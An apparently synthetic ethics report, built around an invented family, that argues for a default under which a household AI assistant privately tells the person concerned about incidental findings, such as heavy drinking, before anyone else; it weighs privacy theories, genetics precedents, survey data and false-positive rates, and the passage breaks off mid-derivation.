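# Telling the Person Concerned First: A Default Rule for What a Household AI Notices

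## What is the rule, and when would a household assistant need it?

A household AI assistant is software that listens, watches or reads sensors in a home and acts for the people who live there. It will eventually pick up a sign of something nobody asked it to look for, such as one person drinking more. Under the person-first rule, a proposed default for these cases, the assistant first raises it privately with the person concerned and lets that person decide who else should know.

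This report uses one invented family as its example throughout. Ana set up the assistant, which runs on speakers in the kitchen and living room, a camera at the front door and an app that handles the shopping. She is the account holder, the member who controls its settings, logs and alerts. Her husband Ben has begun drinking heavily. They have a 15-year-old son and a 6-year-old daughter, and Ben's mother, who is growing forgetful, lives with them. Over six weeks the assistant has processed extra orders of wine, picked up the clink of bottles after midnight and had trouble recognizing Ben's slurred voice commands, though any one of these alone could have an innocent explanation.

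Together they amount to a finding, which is a sign about a household member that the assistant has noticed or inferred without anyone asking it to look. Ben is the detected person, whose body, state or conduct the finding describes. The person at risk is whoever would come to harm if the finding is true and nobody acts. That may be Ben, and it may also be his daughter if he drives her to school.

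### Incidental findings, in the clinic and in the kitchen

The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor who orders a scan of the colon may see a mass on the kidney beside it. *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a report by the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, notes that an incidental finding is traditionally defined as a result outside the original purpose of the test. The report opens with two contrasting cases. In one, a medical student volunteered for a memory study, the researcher saw a mass on her brain scan, and she credits the treatment that followed with saving her life. In the other, a woman collapsed during a marathon, and the emergency team discovered a small brain tumour. She has spent almost ten years anxiously watching a growth that may never affect her health.

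The commission classified results by what the practitioner had set out to find. A primary finding is what the test was meant to find. An incidental finding is anticipatable if practitioners know that the test can produce it, however rarely, and unanticipatable if current science gives them no way to know. A secondary finding is one the practitioner deliberately seeks alongside the main target. A discovery finding comes from a test meant to reveal anything of interest, such as a whole-body "wellness scan".

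Ben's drinking is an anticipatable incidental finding. Ana wanted the assistant for timers, music and groceries, but any maker that puts a microphone in a kitchen can foresee that it will pick up such things. If she had told the assistant to keep an eye on Ben, his drinking would be a primary finding, and the argument would be about her instruction. The boundary can shift. The commission expected some incidental findings to become deliberately sought ones as expert bodies listed them, and a software update that adds a "wellbeing" feature could make the same change in a home assistant overnight.

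A brain scan happens once, while a home assistant never stops. The closest research parallel is deep phenotyping, a kind of psychiatric research that combines a person's live digital traces (texts, location, data from wearables) with biomedical data and usually searches the mixture with machine learning. Kim, Hsu and colleagues, in *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, assign four features to what turns up:

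- Findings are specific, because the data fix where and when something happened and for how long. The assistant has Ben slurring his words in the kitchen at 11:40 on Tuesday, which is a good deal more exposing than "drinks too much".
- They are actionable, because the observations arrive in real time and somebody could step in.
- They are numerous, and every added data stream multiplies them.
- They are probabilistic: an algorithm that keeps changing deduces them from several observations, none of which settles the matter.

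Kim and colleagues illustrate these features with three hypothetical research participants. A woman six months sober asks the study to text her when she nears a bar or liquor store. A man two years sober relapses, turns up drunk at work and loses his job, then realises that the researchers could probably have seen it coming and wishes someone had reached out to him. A third man's phone places him where he last overdosed, while his wearable shows his breathing rate collapsing, and the question is whether to call an ambulance. Kim and colleagues leave all three cases unresolved, but the first two concern messages to the participants themselves, with no suggestion of calling the second man's employer. Only the third, in which a man could die within minutes, concerns contacting someone else.

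### Agreeing in advance

The commission mainly advised planning before testing. It asked clinicians, researchers and companies that sell tests directly to consumers to describe the findings likely to arise and say which they would and would not report to the person tested. Clinicians should agree on the scope with the patient and respect a wish not to know, as far as their duty to the patient allows. Researchers should have a plan for findings they can anticipate and a process for those they can't, both reviewed by an ethics board, and should tell participants whether and how they can opt out. If a researcher unexpectedly finds something potentially lifesaving about someone who has opted out, the researcher should take it to the board. The commission wanted consumer companies, which are in the position most like that of an assistant's maker, to adopt public, industry-wide practices on when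 and how to disclose findings.

A plan need not call for disclosure. When a hospital tests a living kidney donor and a recipient who believe they are related by blood, the test may reveal that they are not. Hospitals can anticipate this, and the commission noted that many people argue they should often not disclose it. Its national predecessor had gone further in 1999 and treated the return of any research result as exceptional, to be considered only if the result was scientifically valid, mattered significantly to the participant's health, and something could be done about it.

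This advice runs into two problems in a home, and the first is the volume of findings. Kim and colleagues call it unrealistic to anticipate and fully discuss every possible finding during a consent conversation, because there are so many data streams and machine learning can turn up things no one could have foreseen. Shen, Baum and Martinez-Martin (2024), in *Returning Individual Research Results from Digital Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, likewise judge the existing ethical frameworks inadequate for so many sensitive results about real-world behaviour.

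The second problem is that Ana accepted the terms, but the finding is about Ben. In a clinic, the person who consents is normally the person who is tested and gets the result, so the question of who hears first hardly comes up. *Smart homes, private homes?* (Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 20 researchers on a large British smart-home health project. Most wanted to solve ethical problems by giving the user a choice. One said this works for a person who records only himself but becomes less clear once he has a family. Another, asked about visiting children, thought the user would probably have to be responsible for informing everyone. A third worried that parents could follow their children's every step.

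In an earlier report on genome sequencing, the same commission recommended that the consent process convey whether practitioners will communicate incidental findings and to whom. A household most needs to settle the second question, and it can do so without listing everything the microphones might pick up. A rule about who is told covers unforeseeable findings as well as foreseeable ones. That is a fair reason to want some default, but it doesn't yet show that the default should be to tell the person concerned first.

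### What home products sense in 2026, and whom they alert

Security cameras used to send motion alerts, but now they send written descriptions to the customer's phone, which are sometimes badly wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, Wyze, a camera maker that claims more than 13 million users, introduced AI-written descriptions in early 2025, and Amazon's Ring offers a similar service. These messages can already tell one member of a household about another. A Ring spokesman told the reporter that customers like knowing that a family member got home safely.

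Ring is also attaching names to faces. Its Familiar Faces feature, which Boston 25 News described in *Is Ring's facial recognition a big help or Big Brother?*, learns the faces of people around the home once the customer opts in, and the customer can silence alerts about people it recognizes. Nobody asks the other people whose faces it learns, such as the mail carrier, whether they agree. One doorbell camera owner complained to the station of a "written narrative" of everything that happens in front of the camera, day and night. Hall (2026), in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, reported in June that Google's cameras would also soon identify people, by how they dress.

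Products for older people collect more information about the body. Sensi.AI sells an audio monitoring system for elder care that, according to Globes' *8 Sensi.AI*, records falling objects, bathroom use, groans, weeping, laughter and everything the person says. It can infer a urinary tract infection from the length, frequency and timing of bathroom visits. According to the company's announcement, *Sensi.AI Expands Care Intelligence Platform to Senior Living Communities* (2026), the system detects more than 100 "care signals", including emotional distress and cognitive decline, and alerts care teams in real time. Home Halo (2026), a care franchise that partners with Sensi.AI, puts three audio devices in each participating home to analyse sound continuously.

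Sensi looks for most of these signals on purpose, so they are not incidental, and in the commission's terms the product comes close to a wellness scan that never ends. But a system built to watch one person will also pick up others. *Sensi Launches "Project Uplift" To Recognize America's Home Care Agencies* (2026), another company release, describes an agency owner who received an alert about a client. The caregiver on site told him all was well, but he insisted that the caregiver knock on the door of the client's adult daughter, who turned out to be having a seizure. The company chose this anecdote, and the release doesn't make clear whether the devices had picked up the daughter or the owner had a good hunch. Still, it shows how a device installed for one resident can lead to a finding about another, in this case one where a private message to the person concerned would have been useless.

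Who receives the alerts depends on who pays. Sensi's chief executive, Romi Gubes, told Globes that her customers are care companies because they can act on an alert. She added that families who learn that a patient is in distress for many hours a day will be willing to buy a larger package of care, so the care companies have a commercial reason to pass the news on. Other makers sell to the relatives. Schlosser (2026), in *Startup uses motion sensors and AI to tell families*, reported in November on a camera-free system that informs families when an ageing parent's routine changes. Its founder, the former Microsoft executive Michael Nassirian, built it after his mother-in-law hurt herself in a fall and told no one. Someone in her position who lived with the system would lose the option of keeping the fall to herself.

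None of these accounts describes an assistant that tells the person it observed before telling anyone else. People do hear about themselves when they happen to be the customer. For example, a woman in Florida was sweeping up in brown sportswear when her camera mistook her for a brown bear and warned her that one was in the yard.

### The rule in steps

For Ben, the person-first rule would run as follows.

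1. The assistant judges whether the sign is reliable and serious enough to mention to anybody.
2. It checks for circumstances that override the default. There may be imminent danger, meaning serious harm likely to happen before the detected person could hear of the finding and act: Ben, drunk, is looking for the car keys. The detected person may be a young child, or may lack decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information needed for a particular decision and to communicate a choice. Ben's mother may have it for some decisions and not for others. Or the message may amount to tipping off, which means alerting someone who is causing harm that the harm has come to notice, so that they can retaliate or hide it. If the assistant had heard Ben hit his mother, Ben would be the wrong person to tell.
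3. If nothing overrides the default, the assistant tells Ben what it noticed, at a moment when he is alone.
4. It asks whether he wants wider disclosure, that is, whether it should pass the finding to anyone other than him, inside or outside the home.
5. It does what he decides. If he wants nobody told, Ana gets no alert and finds no entry in the logs.

### Order and control

Under the rule, the detected person hears first and decides who else, if anyone, is told. Someone could accept either of these claims without the other.

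Someone who accepts order but rejects control could have the assistant speak to Ben on Monday and to Ana on Friday, whatever Ben replied. Ben could tell Ana himself before Friday, but he couldn't keep it from her. Control without order is also easy to arrange. In January, while sober, Ben might have told the assistant to call his brother before raising any serious sign with Ben. His brother would then be a nominated contact, someone a person has chosen in advance to hear of such a sign, and Ben would have used his control to give up being told first.

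The claim about control also needs more support than the claim about order. Telling Ben first means Ana finds out a few days later. Giving him control may mean she never finds out about something that she and the children live with, so anyone who defends it has to explain why his say over information about himself should outweigh that.

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (Wen, Liu and Yao, 2025) offers evidence related to the control claim. The researchers had 13 American parents, each with a child aged 13 to 15, imagine AI agents for keeping the family safe. The children wanted autonomy in how safety information reached their parents, and the researchers propose "conversational consent", in which an agent asks the person before telling others. The study involved few families, and they designed the agents only on paper, so it records a preference and cannot show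 how the arrangement would work in practice.

### The four rival defaults

A maker that rejects the person-first rule still has to decide what its assistant should do with what it notices. Researchers in machine ethics have set out most of the alternatives with a single case. In *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room and can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert the police as well. The system weighs norms from the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. One norm calls for alerting the parents when a child behaves badly, another rules out alerting the police once the parents know, and a third calls for reporting illegal behaviour to the police. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the same example and describes the procedure. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments settle the matter. If they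 don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, and if that also fails, it applies a rule about whose view prevails.

The teenager has no separate say in that decision, because the family counts as one party, and none of the three choices is to tell the teenager. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) retells the story with a daughter in a conservative state and adds the option of informing the smoker, but its machine also reasons on behalf of the family as a whole.

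Telling the account holder is the default closest to how the camera products work. Ana would get a notification about Ben. This is simple to build, since the software is already linked to her phone, but it gives the news to whoever installed the system, which is often not neutral. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study with domestic workers in the UK, found that in many households men managed the devices and permissions while women were "passenger users" on whom the devices collected data. Ana and Ben reverse that pattern, since Ana holds the account. If Ana were the one drinking, both this default and the person-first rule would tell her first, and Ben would hear nothing unless she chose to tell him.

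Telling all the adults removes the installer's privilege, but Ben would learn of the finding at the same time as his wife and his mother, with no time to prepare what to tell either of them. The 15-year-old son would not be told, although three adults would know.

An outside authority could be the police, a doctor or a child-protection service. The case for telling one is clearest when nobody in the home can act safely, or when the adults are the problem. As a general default, telling an authority would bring a family's private trouble to strangers with powers over that family. The Jiminy example includes a norm against reporting the manufacturer's customers to the police unless the law requires it. Sensi's care agencies are a milder variant, because they are outsiders whom somebody has hired.

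The last default is to tell nobody. This spares Ben the embarrassment of a machine raising his drinking, and it spares everyone the consequences of a mistake. But it also leaves the participant in the second phenotyping case out of a job and wondering why no one spoke up. Even if the assistant says nothing, Ana, who controls the logs, can still see the wine orders in the shopping history and the garbled commands in the voice log.

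## What are the arguments for telling the person first, and what are the objections?

There are three arguments for raising the drinking with Ben and leaving Ana out unless he agrees: the information is his, he is the one who can change his drinking, and people evade or unplug a device that reports on them. These arguments don't all support the whole rule, because a reason to tell Ben first may not be a good reason to let him decide whether Ana is ever told.

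### Whose information is it?

The argument from control of personal information has three premises.

1. A person has the first claim on facts about their own body and conduct.
2. Sharing a home with other people does not transfer that claim to them.
3. A fact that a device has sensed is no different, in this respect, from a fact the person has confided.

If all three hold, the assistant is like a friend Ben has confessed to, and it should tell Ana only if he agrees. Unless Ben has already decided whether Ana may know, giving him this control also means telling him first, because the assistant can't ask for his agreement without telling him what Ana would learn.

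The first premise is familiar but recent. Evans, in *In the Medical Privacy of One's Own Home*, dates the dominance of privacy as personal control to the period after the 1970s and compares its present status to that of a religious belief. She also collects the objections. One is that consent is often uninformed. In one survey, 97 percent of Americans recalled being asked to agree to a company's privacy policy, but only 9 percent said they always read the policy. Another is that people can have control without privacy, as when someone broadcasts their own surgery. Neither objection weakens Ben's claim much. He would be answering one concrete question about one finding, and his freedom to give up his privacy doesn't justify the assistant giving it up for him.

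Her observation that privacy is interdependent is more awkward. Other people's choices reveal facts about us, and Ana can already see the wine in the shopping history. Ben cannot control what Ana works out for herself, but he could still control whether the assistant connects the orders with the bottles and the slurred commands for her.

The third premise is the weakest as a description of the actual situation. A friend keeps a secret because somebody chose to share it, but Ben told the assistant nothing. Evans notes that guests in our homes are generally free to repeat what they learn there, so a host's main protection is to choose friends carefully and stop inviting the indiscreet. On that view, the assistant is like a houseguest who happened to hear bottles and is generally free to mention them.

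One reply draws on Evans's own example of the Holter monitor, a wearable heart recorder in use since 1961. The patient doesn't confide a heart rhythm to anyone, because a machine senses it. The recording is still confidential, because everyone who handles it works within a care relationship and owes the patient confidentiality. Confidentiality thus depends on the duty of whoever holds the information, however they got it. But this reply doesn't cover many home health devices, because, as Evans adds, their makers owe no such duty. Ben can't remove the assistant either, because Ana controls it. The third premise is therefore best read as a demand that makers accept a comparable duty for any assistant that can sense what a patient's monitor senses.

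### Contextual integrity

The cases of the houseguest and the heart monitor suggest that the same fact can be shared properly by one route and improperly by another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on this idea. Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, explain that in her theory privacy consists in information flowing in ways that fit the norms of the context, rather than in secrecy, access controls or even informed consent. To judge a flow, one must specify five parameters, and a change in any of them can change the verdict.

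| Parameter | What it fixes | An alert to Ana | A private message to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whom the information is about | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | Who passes it on | The assistant | The assistant |
| Recipient | Who receives it | Ana | Ben |
| Attribute | The type of information | Six weeks of apparent heavy drinking | The same |
| Transmission principle | The condition on the flow | She holds the account | In confidence, and no further without his consent |

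Ana could learn of the drinking from Ben himself, from a worried brother-in-law or by walking into the kitchen at midnight, and none of these would break a norm of marriage. The alert differs in its sender and in its transmission principle, the condition under which information is passed on. Spouses have long had expectations about what friends and relatives may tell them, but they have none yet about a smart speaker bought for timers and groceries. The condition here is that Ana pays for the speaker, and nobody would accept that as a reason for a neighbour to pass on gossip.

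The sender is hard to identify in Ben's case. Cuadra and colleagues debated how to classify a voice assistant and decided to treat it as a medium, like a telephone, with a person always doing the sending. That works if Ben dictates a message, but the assistant assembled this one itself from what it noticed about bottles, orders and failed commands. So either the assistant is the sender or the information flow has no sender.

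Contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms people hold, however, so it does not leave the decision to Ben. If a couple tell each other everything, their norm is that Ana should hear. One response is to learn the particular person's preferences. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) argues that general norms don't capture what an individual wants. Its agent follows a user's earlier decision when that decision logically settles the new case (someone who gave a bank their full social security number would also give it part of the number), and otherwise asks the user. The paper's formal definition treats the user and the data subject as the same person, but in Ana's house, "ask the user" could mean asking Ana about Ben. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models protect personal information, extends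 contextual integrity to scenarios that concern several people at once, which a household assistant would face every day.

*Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) reports a survey on how acceptable people found information flows built from the five parameters. Average scores were below zero even for the best-liked senders. Power meters ranged from -0.51 to -0.23 depending on the type of information, while security cameras and refrigerators scored as low as -0.87. Adding a condition usually raised the score, and only two conditions, use for advertising and indefinite storage, scored worse than no stated condition. This gives some support to the idea that "in confidence" would make a message more acceptable. But each figure averages over many recipients, so it cannot show what a husband would let his wife hear.

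A newer survey points the other way. In *Privacy across the boundary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 412 users of home assistants in China how risky they found various uses of their data. Perceived risk rose sharply when data left the home network and when the provider passed it to third parties. If people care mainly about whether data leaves the home, an alert that stays inside it may trouble them less than Ben's defenders suppose. But the study concentrated on primary users, who are in Ana's position, and varied how far data travelled from the home and the provider. It did not measure what one member of a household may learn about another.

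### Does Ana own part of it?

The second premise, that sharing a home transfers no claim, is open to the objection that Ana has her own stake. The drinking affects the family's money and evenings, and the safety of a six-year-old on the way to school.

Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management describes how people come to share such claims. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, people regard private information as their property and draw a boundary around it. When they share it, the recipient becomes a co-owner, and the two then have to coordinate how much they share (permeability), who else may know (linkage) and who may pass it on (control). A family can hold a boundary in common, as when everyone knows about a grandfather's prison term and nobody mentions it outside. When someone breaks the expected rules, "boundary turbulence" follows, and people redraw their boundaries.

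If Ben had told Ana in January that he was drinking too much, she would be a co-owner of that information and could reasonably expect to hear how it was going, but he didn't tell her. Zhang and colleagues treat the assistant as an authorised co-owner of what its user shares with it, but here Ana, not Ben, authorised it. Ben will feel turbulence if the assistant tells Ana, and so will Ana if she discovers in the autumn that the assistant raised the matter with Ben in spring and said nothing to her. Petronio's theory predicts both reactions well but does not settle whether Ben or Ana has the better complaint.

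Medical genetics offers an argument that people can co-own information that nobody has shared with them. Parker and Lucassen (2004), in *Genetic information*, describe Helen Cross, who carries the mutation that gave her four-year-old son Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a severe inherited muscle disease. Her sister, Penelope Yates, is ten weeks pregnant and has been referred to the genetics team. If Helen's test result belongs to her, the team needs her permission to use it for Penelope. If it belongs to the family, it is like money in a joint bank account, to which both sisters have access. Parker and Lucassen take the second view. *Exploring the potential duty of care in clinical genomics under UK law* explains that, on this view, clinicians would routinely share results with relatives unless sharing put the patient at risk of serious harm.

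Patients accept much of this. For *Is this knowledge mine and nobody else's?*, Dheensa, Fenwick and Lucassen (2016) interviewed 33 people in England, most of whom had a hereditary condition. Almost all thought genetic information belonged essentially to the family. Several said it was selfish not to share it, and none thought clinicians should respect a refusal on the grounds that the information was private. However, the interviewees were volunteers, and none had withheld a result themselves.

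The joint account doesn't fit Ben's drinking well. Most of the patients saw the gene as the family's but the condition's effect on their daily lives as more personal. One woman with Alport syndrome, an inherited kidney disease, said that its effect on her was personal but that the gene was not hers to own. Ben's drinking is entirely a matter of daily life. Ana shares its consequences, but she learns nothing about her own body from it, whereas Penelope may learn about hers from Helen's result. Drinking is also highly stigmatised, and another participant worried that once clinicians could share genetic results without consent, they might do the same with more stigmatising medical information.

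This reply defeats the account analogy, but Ana still has a stake. The patients' main reason for sharing was that it could prevent an illness or a death, and Ana can give the same reason if Ben drives drunk with their daughter. But while an account holder can check the balance at any time, someone who might be harmed has a claim to whatever protects her, and that claim is stronger when the danger is greater. If Ben gets drunk on a Friday and sleeps it off, Ana still has a stake, but a small one.

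Practice in genetics is closer to this second model. *Using a genetic test result in the care of family members* reports that clinicians think they may use one patient's result for a relative only if the patient consents or if not using it would risk death or serious harm, and that they hesitate even then. The paper itself argues for wider use. Lucassen and Clarke, who have helped run a British forum on such cases for 20 years, wrote *In the family* (2021) together about where they agree, because they so often appear to differ.

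*Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* describes the usual first step as encouraging patients to tell their relatives themselves and supporting them as they do. It also considers two ways to avoid a clash if the patient refuses. A clinic could make testing conditional on a promise to share, but that pressures the patient to consent, and the patient can withdraw that consent later. Or the clinic could warn relatives in general terms without naming anyone, but modern families are so small that the relatives will often guess who it is. In Ana's house, everyone would quickly guess that a notice saying "someone here is drinking more" was about Ben.

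### Families that decide together

Another objection challenges the first premise by denying that the individual is the right unit for making decisions. Ruiping Fan (1997), in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination*, contrasts two principles of autonomy. The Western principle requires self-determination, treats a person's good as subjective and values independence. The East Asian principle requires family-determination, treats the good as objective and values harmonious dependence. Fan argues that the two have no common content, whereas many bioethicists would call them local interpretations of one shared principle. From the East Asian standpoint, a private message to Ben would separate him from the people he ought to be deciding with.

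The best-known figures on the subject come from *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995). The researchers interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over about a patient with incurable metastatic cancer. The interviews took place at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, with 200 people from each of four ethnic groups.

| Group | Tell the patient the diagnosis | Tell the patient they will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
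|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

In every group, at least 90 percent thought the doctor should tell the family. For a household, that figure matters as much as the differences between the groups, because it suggests that even people who firmly believe in telling the patient expect the family to be told too. It does not show that they would overrule the patient, since Blackhall and colleagues asked about the patient and the family in separate questions and did not ask what the doctor should do if the patient objected. Terminal cancer also differs from drinking in that few people would blame the patient for it, and relatives usually have to provide the care.

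A maker should not use the survey to guess a person's preference from their surname, because opinions differed within ethnic groups. Korean Americans split almost evenly on disclosing the diagnosis, and 83 percent of more acculturated Mexican Americans favoured telling the patient, compared with 60 percent of those who were less acculturated. Blackhall and colleagues concluded that doctors should ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave this to their families.

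A case from CancerNetwork shows why the assistant should tell the person first. A 37-year-old ultra-orthodox Jewish mother had advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asked the oncologist not to tell her how serious it was, explaining that in their culture the information should go to her husband, who would decide with his rabbi what she should know. When her family was out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know. A doctor who always went to the family first might never have learned this. If the assistant goes to Ben first and he would rather have Ana handle it, he can say so in a sentence, and little is lost.

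*Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* similarly defends the Western principle by arguing that people can specify respect for autonomy so that it accommodates family decisions. A couple could tell the assistant to bring anything serious to both of them together. This setting is workable, but Fan would have reason to object, because a family practice that any member can switch off already puts the individual first.

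### The account holder's claim

Ana also has the simpler argument that she bought the speaker. A burglar alarm alerts its owner, and she may see no reason for the speaker to serve anyone else.

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) reports that products often follow this logic already. Designers tend to treat a household as a single unit, and whoever pays for a shared account can often see everyone's data. Cuadra and colleagues point out that anyone with the account password for Amazon's Alexa can reach the saved recordings of everyone who has spoken to it. Netflix let a family set up several profiles, but with no privacy between them. YouTube TV offered an alternative by letting each person protect their profile with a password. The maker decides what Ana can see of Ben, and owning the hardware doesn't settle what the maker should choose.

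Owners are less possessive than this argument implies, at least towards people they live with. Cobb, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *I would have to evaluate their objections*, asked 386 American adults whether they would turn off or move a smart device that made someone else uncomfortable. For a person they lived with, 76 percent said yes, 15 percent said no and 9 percent said it would depend. The share saying yes was 65 percent for visiting friends and relatives, 36 percent for people working in the home and 29 percent for neighbours. Respondents were answering about an imagined request, and only six described having dealt with a device through such a conversation.

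The conditions people attached are worse for Ben. Those who answered "it depends" most often wanted to judge the reason for the discomfort first. One would consider switching devices off for a cultural objection but not for a cousin worried about Big Brother. A member of one of the focus groups that preceded the survey pointed out that raising a privacy concern makes you look suspicious. Ben cannot ask Ana, the account holder, to stop the alerts about his drinking without giving her the reason, so having to negotiate with her would expose what he wants to keep private.

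In *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), respondents judged what someone should do before bringing a voice assistant into a home shared with parents, a partner or housemates. They agreed more strongly on informing everyone than on consulting them, although they generally expected partners to consult each other. People may feel a firmer right to be told than to be asked, which bears on the difference between order and control. These judgments were about installing the device, so they only suggest how people might feel about what it later notices.

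Because Ana owns the speaker, she can unplug it, move it out of the kitchen or refuse to have one that registers drinking at all. A landlord has comparable powers over a flat but still has no claim to hear what the tenants say in it.

### Who can do something about it?

The argument from agency, which does not depend on ownership, starts from the premise that a finding is worth passing on only if somebody can act on it. What matters most here is that Ben drink less, and only he can do that. He can do it deliberately only if he knows there is something to change, so the assistant should tell him.

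Ben may not know how his drinking looks from outside, though a sceptic will object that he knows already because he poured the wine. His orders have grown over six weeks, and the kitchen speaker can't recognise his words after eleven at night. Telling him first also lets him correct a mistake, for example if the bottles were left over from a neighbour's party. Whether a message like this leads people into treatment is a separate, empirical question.

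The claim that nobody else can act is more problematic. Ana cannot make Ben stop drinking, but she can hide the car keys, take over the school run or tell him that the marriage is at risk. If the aim is for a six-year-old to travel with a sober driver, Ana may be better placed than Ben to ensure it. The argument therefore supports telling whoever can reduce the harm in question, which will not always be the detected person.

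Even where it is Ben, the argument shows only that he should hear, and Ana could hear at the same time. To justify telling Ben first, his defender has to add that he can go to Ana with a plan if he learns in private, but will start by defending himself if she already knows. That seems plausible. To justify giving Ben control, the defender would also have to show that he is less likely to change if Ana knows, and in many marriages a husband will be more likely to change if his wife knows.

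### What people do to a device that reports on them

According to the argument from trust, the assistant can help a household only while people leave it switched on and behave normally around it. People who expect a device to report on them avoid it, mute it or unplug it, and alerts to the account holder give everyone else in the house reason to expect such reports. On this argument, even Ana does better under the person-first rule, since she would otherwise be paying for a speaker that everyone else avoids.

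People do these things. When Cobb and colleagues asked what respondents had done to feel more comfortable around smart devices, 54 described direct steps such as unplugging, muting or covering them. Another 30 had changed their own behaviour, such as by moving a conversation elsewhere or cutting a visit short. The question was optional and open-ended, so the answers are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. The respondents were also reacting to data collection in general, and a private message to Ben would show him that data is being collected. He may then start drinking in the garage to avoid the kitchen speaker.

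Ana's trust matters too, and she has the password. If she finds out that the assistant raised the drinking with Ben months ago while he went on driving the children, she has at least as much reason to unplug it as Ben would have had if it had told her first. The trust argument therefore supports an arrangement everyone knew about beforehand more than it supports telling Ben first. Evidence from the genetics patients supports this. Even those who thought of results as the family's wanted to know in advance how clinicians would share them, and Dheensa and colleagues recommend that clinicians who treat disclosure as the default say so at the first consultation. If everyone knew the house rule before Ben drank, "it talks to you first, and to nobody else unless someone is in danger" could earn trust, and so could "it tells both of us".

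### Not wanting to know

The person-first rule rests on the assumption that people want to be told what the assistant notices about them. Ben's mother may be an exception. Suppose the assistant notices that she now asks for the date several times each morning, which might mean early dementia or very little. She may have said years ago that she would not want to know, but under the rule the assistant would still tell her first.

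The right not to know has the same basis as the claim that a person should control information about herself. If she may decide who learns facts about her memory, she may also decide not to learn them herself. The objection therefore requires giving up the automatic private message, but not her control. The argument from agency is also weaker when a person can do little with the news. Dheensa's interviewees thought there could be good reasons to tell relatives about conditions without a treatment, such as early-onset Alzheimer's disease, but found these cases more complicated because of the distress.

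Honouring her wish not to know takes planning, because an assistant that asks whether she would like to hear something about her memory has already told her most of it. She needs to have chosen beforehand which types of finding she wants to hear about, and who should be told in her place. Her choice can determine what she hears, but it does not protect other people from the consequences, so someone has to be told if she starts leaving the gas on. The same issue arises for each additional person told, since the 15-year-old may not want to learn that his grandmother is losing her memory.

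### How far each claim gets

The rule of telling the person concerned first holds up well against the objections. If people should control information about themselves, it nearly always follows that they should hear it first. The argument from agency adds that a man who hears first can bring his wife a plan, and the argument from trust also supports the rule, provided the household knew about it in advance. Ana has to wait longer to find out, which matters little unless someone is in danger in the meantime, and a family-centred household has to change one setting. The rule should give way when the person has recorded a wish not to know.

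The case for letting the person control who else is told is weaker. The argument from agency adds almost nothing to it, and the argument from trust would support any rule that people knew about. It therefore depends on the argument about whose information it is, and the strength of that argument varies with who else wants to hear. Ben's claim is strong against an employer, a neighbour or Ana's sister, and also against Ana as the person who pays for the speaker. It is weakest against Ana as someone he may harm, and the views of the genetics patients are a precedent for overriding it in that case. Most of them thought that clinicians should spend only limited time encouraging a reluctant patient before telling the relatives themselves, so the patient would hear first but could not stop the relatives from being told.

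Ana cannot learn that Ben shouldn't drive without also learning that he drinks, whereas Penelope can be told that a mutation runs in the family without hearing how Helen is coping. Ben can therefore only let Ana know everything or nothing. A maker who gives him that choice has to decide how great the risk to Ana and the children must be before the AI overrides him.

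## How sure must the assistant be before it tells anyone?

So far we have assumed that Ben is drinking heavily. A real assistant would have only the wine orders, the sound of bottles and some garbled commands, and would have to estimate from these how likely he is to be drinking harmfully. How sure it must be before it speaks depends on whom it would tell, because a mistaken message usually does less damage if it reaches only Ben than if it reaches Ana.

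### Why half the flags can be wrong

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 adults drink harmfully. A detector has a sensitivity of 85 percent, so it flags 85 of every 100 harmful drinkers. Its specificity is 90 percent, so it does not flag 90 of every 100 other people.

- Among the 100 harmful drinkers, it flags 85 and misses 15.
- Among the 900 others, it flags 90 and passes over 810.

That makes 175 flags, of which 85, or 49 percent, are correct, even though the detector classifies 895 of the 1,000 people correctly. The share of correct flags is this low because people without the problem outnumber the drinkers nine to one.

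The base rate is the share of people who have a condition. If only 20 of the 1,000 drank harmfully, the same detector would flag 17 of them and 98 others, so 15 percent of its flags would be right. If 300 drank harmfully, 78 percent would be right. A maker can't change the base rate but can make the detector stricter. If 100 drank harmfully and specificity rose to 99 percent while sensitivity stayed at 85 percent, 90 percent of the flags would be right. However, a stricter setting usually misses more harmful drinkers.

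Combining signs also helps if their errors are unrelated. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates as the first but errs independently. Both detectors would flag about 72 of the drinkers and only 9 of the others, so 89 percent of the people flagged by both would be drinkers. But if Ben has started taking allergy tablets that slur his speech, the assistant will make the same mistake every night, and forty nights of slurred speech will be little more evidence of drinking than one. Software that counts each night as fresh evidence will become almost certain, wrongly, that he is drinking.

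### One threshold for Ben, another for Ana

Let p be the probability that the finding is true, B the benefit of a correct message and C the cost of a false one, both compared with saying nothing. Speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

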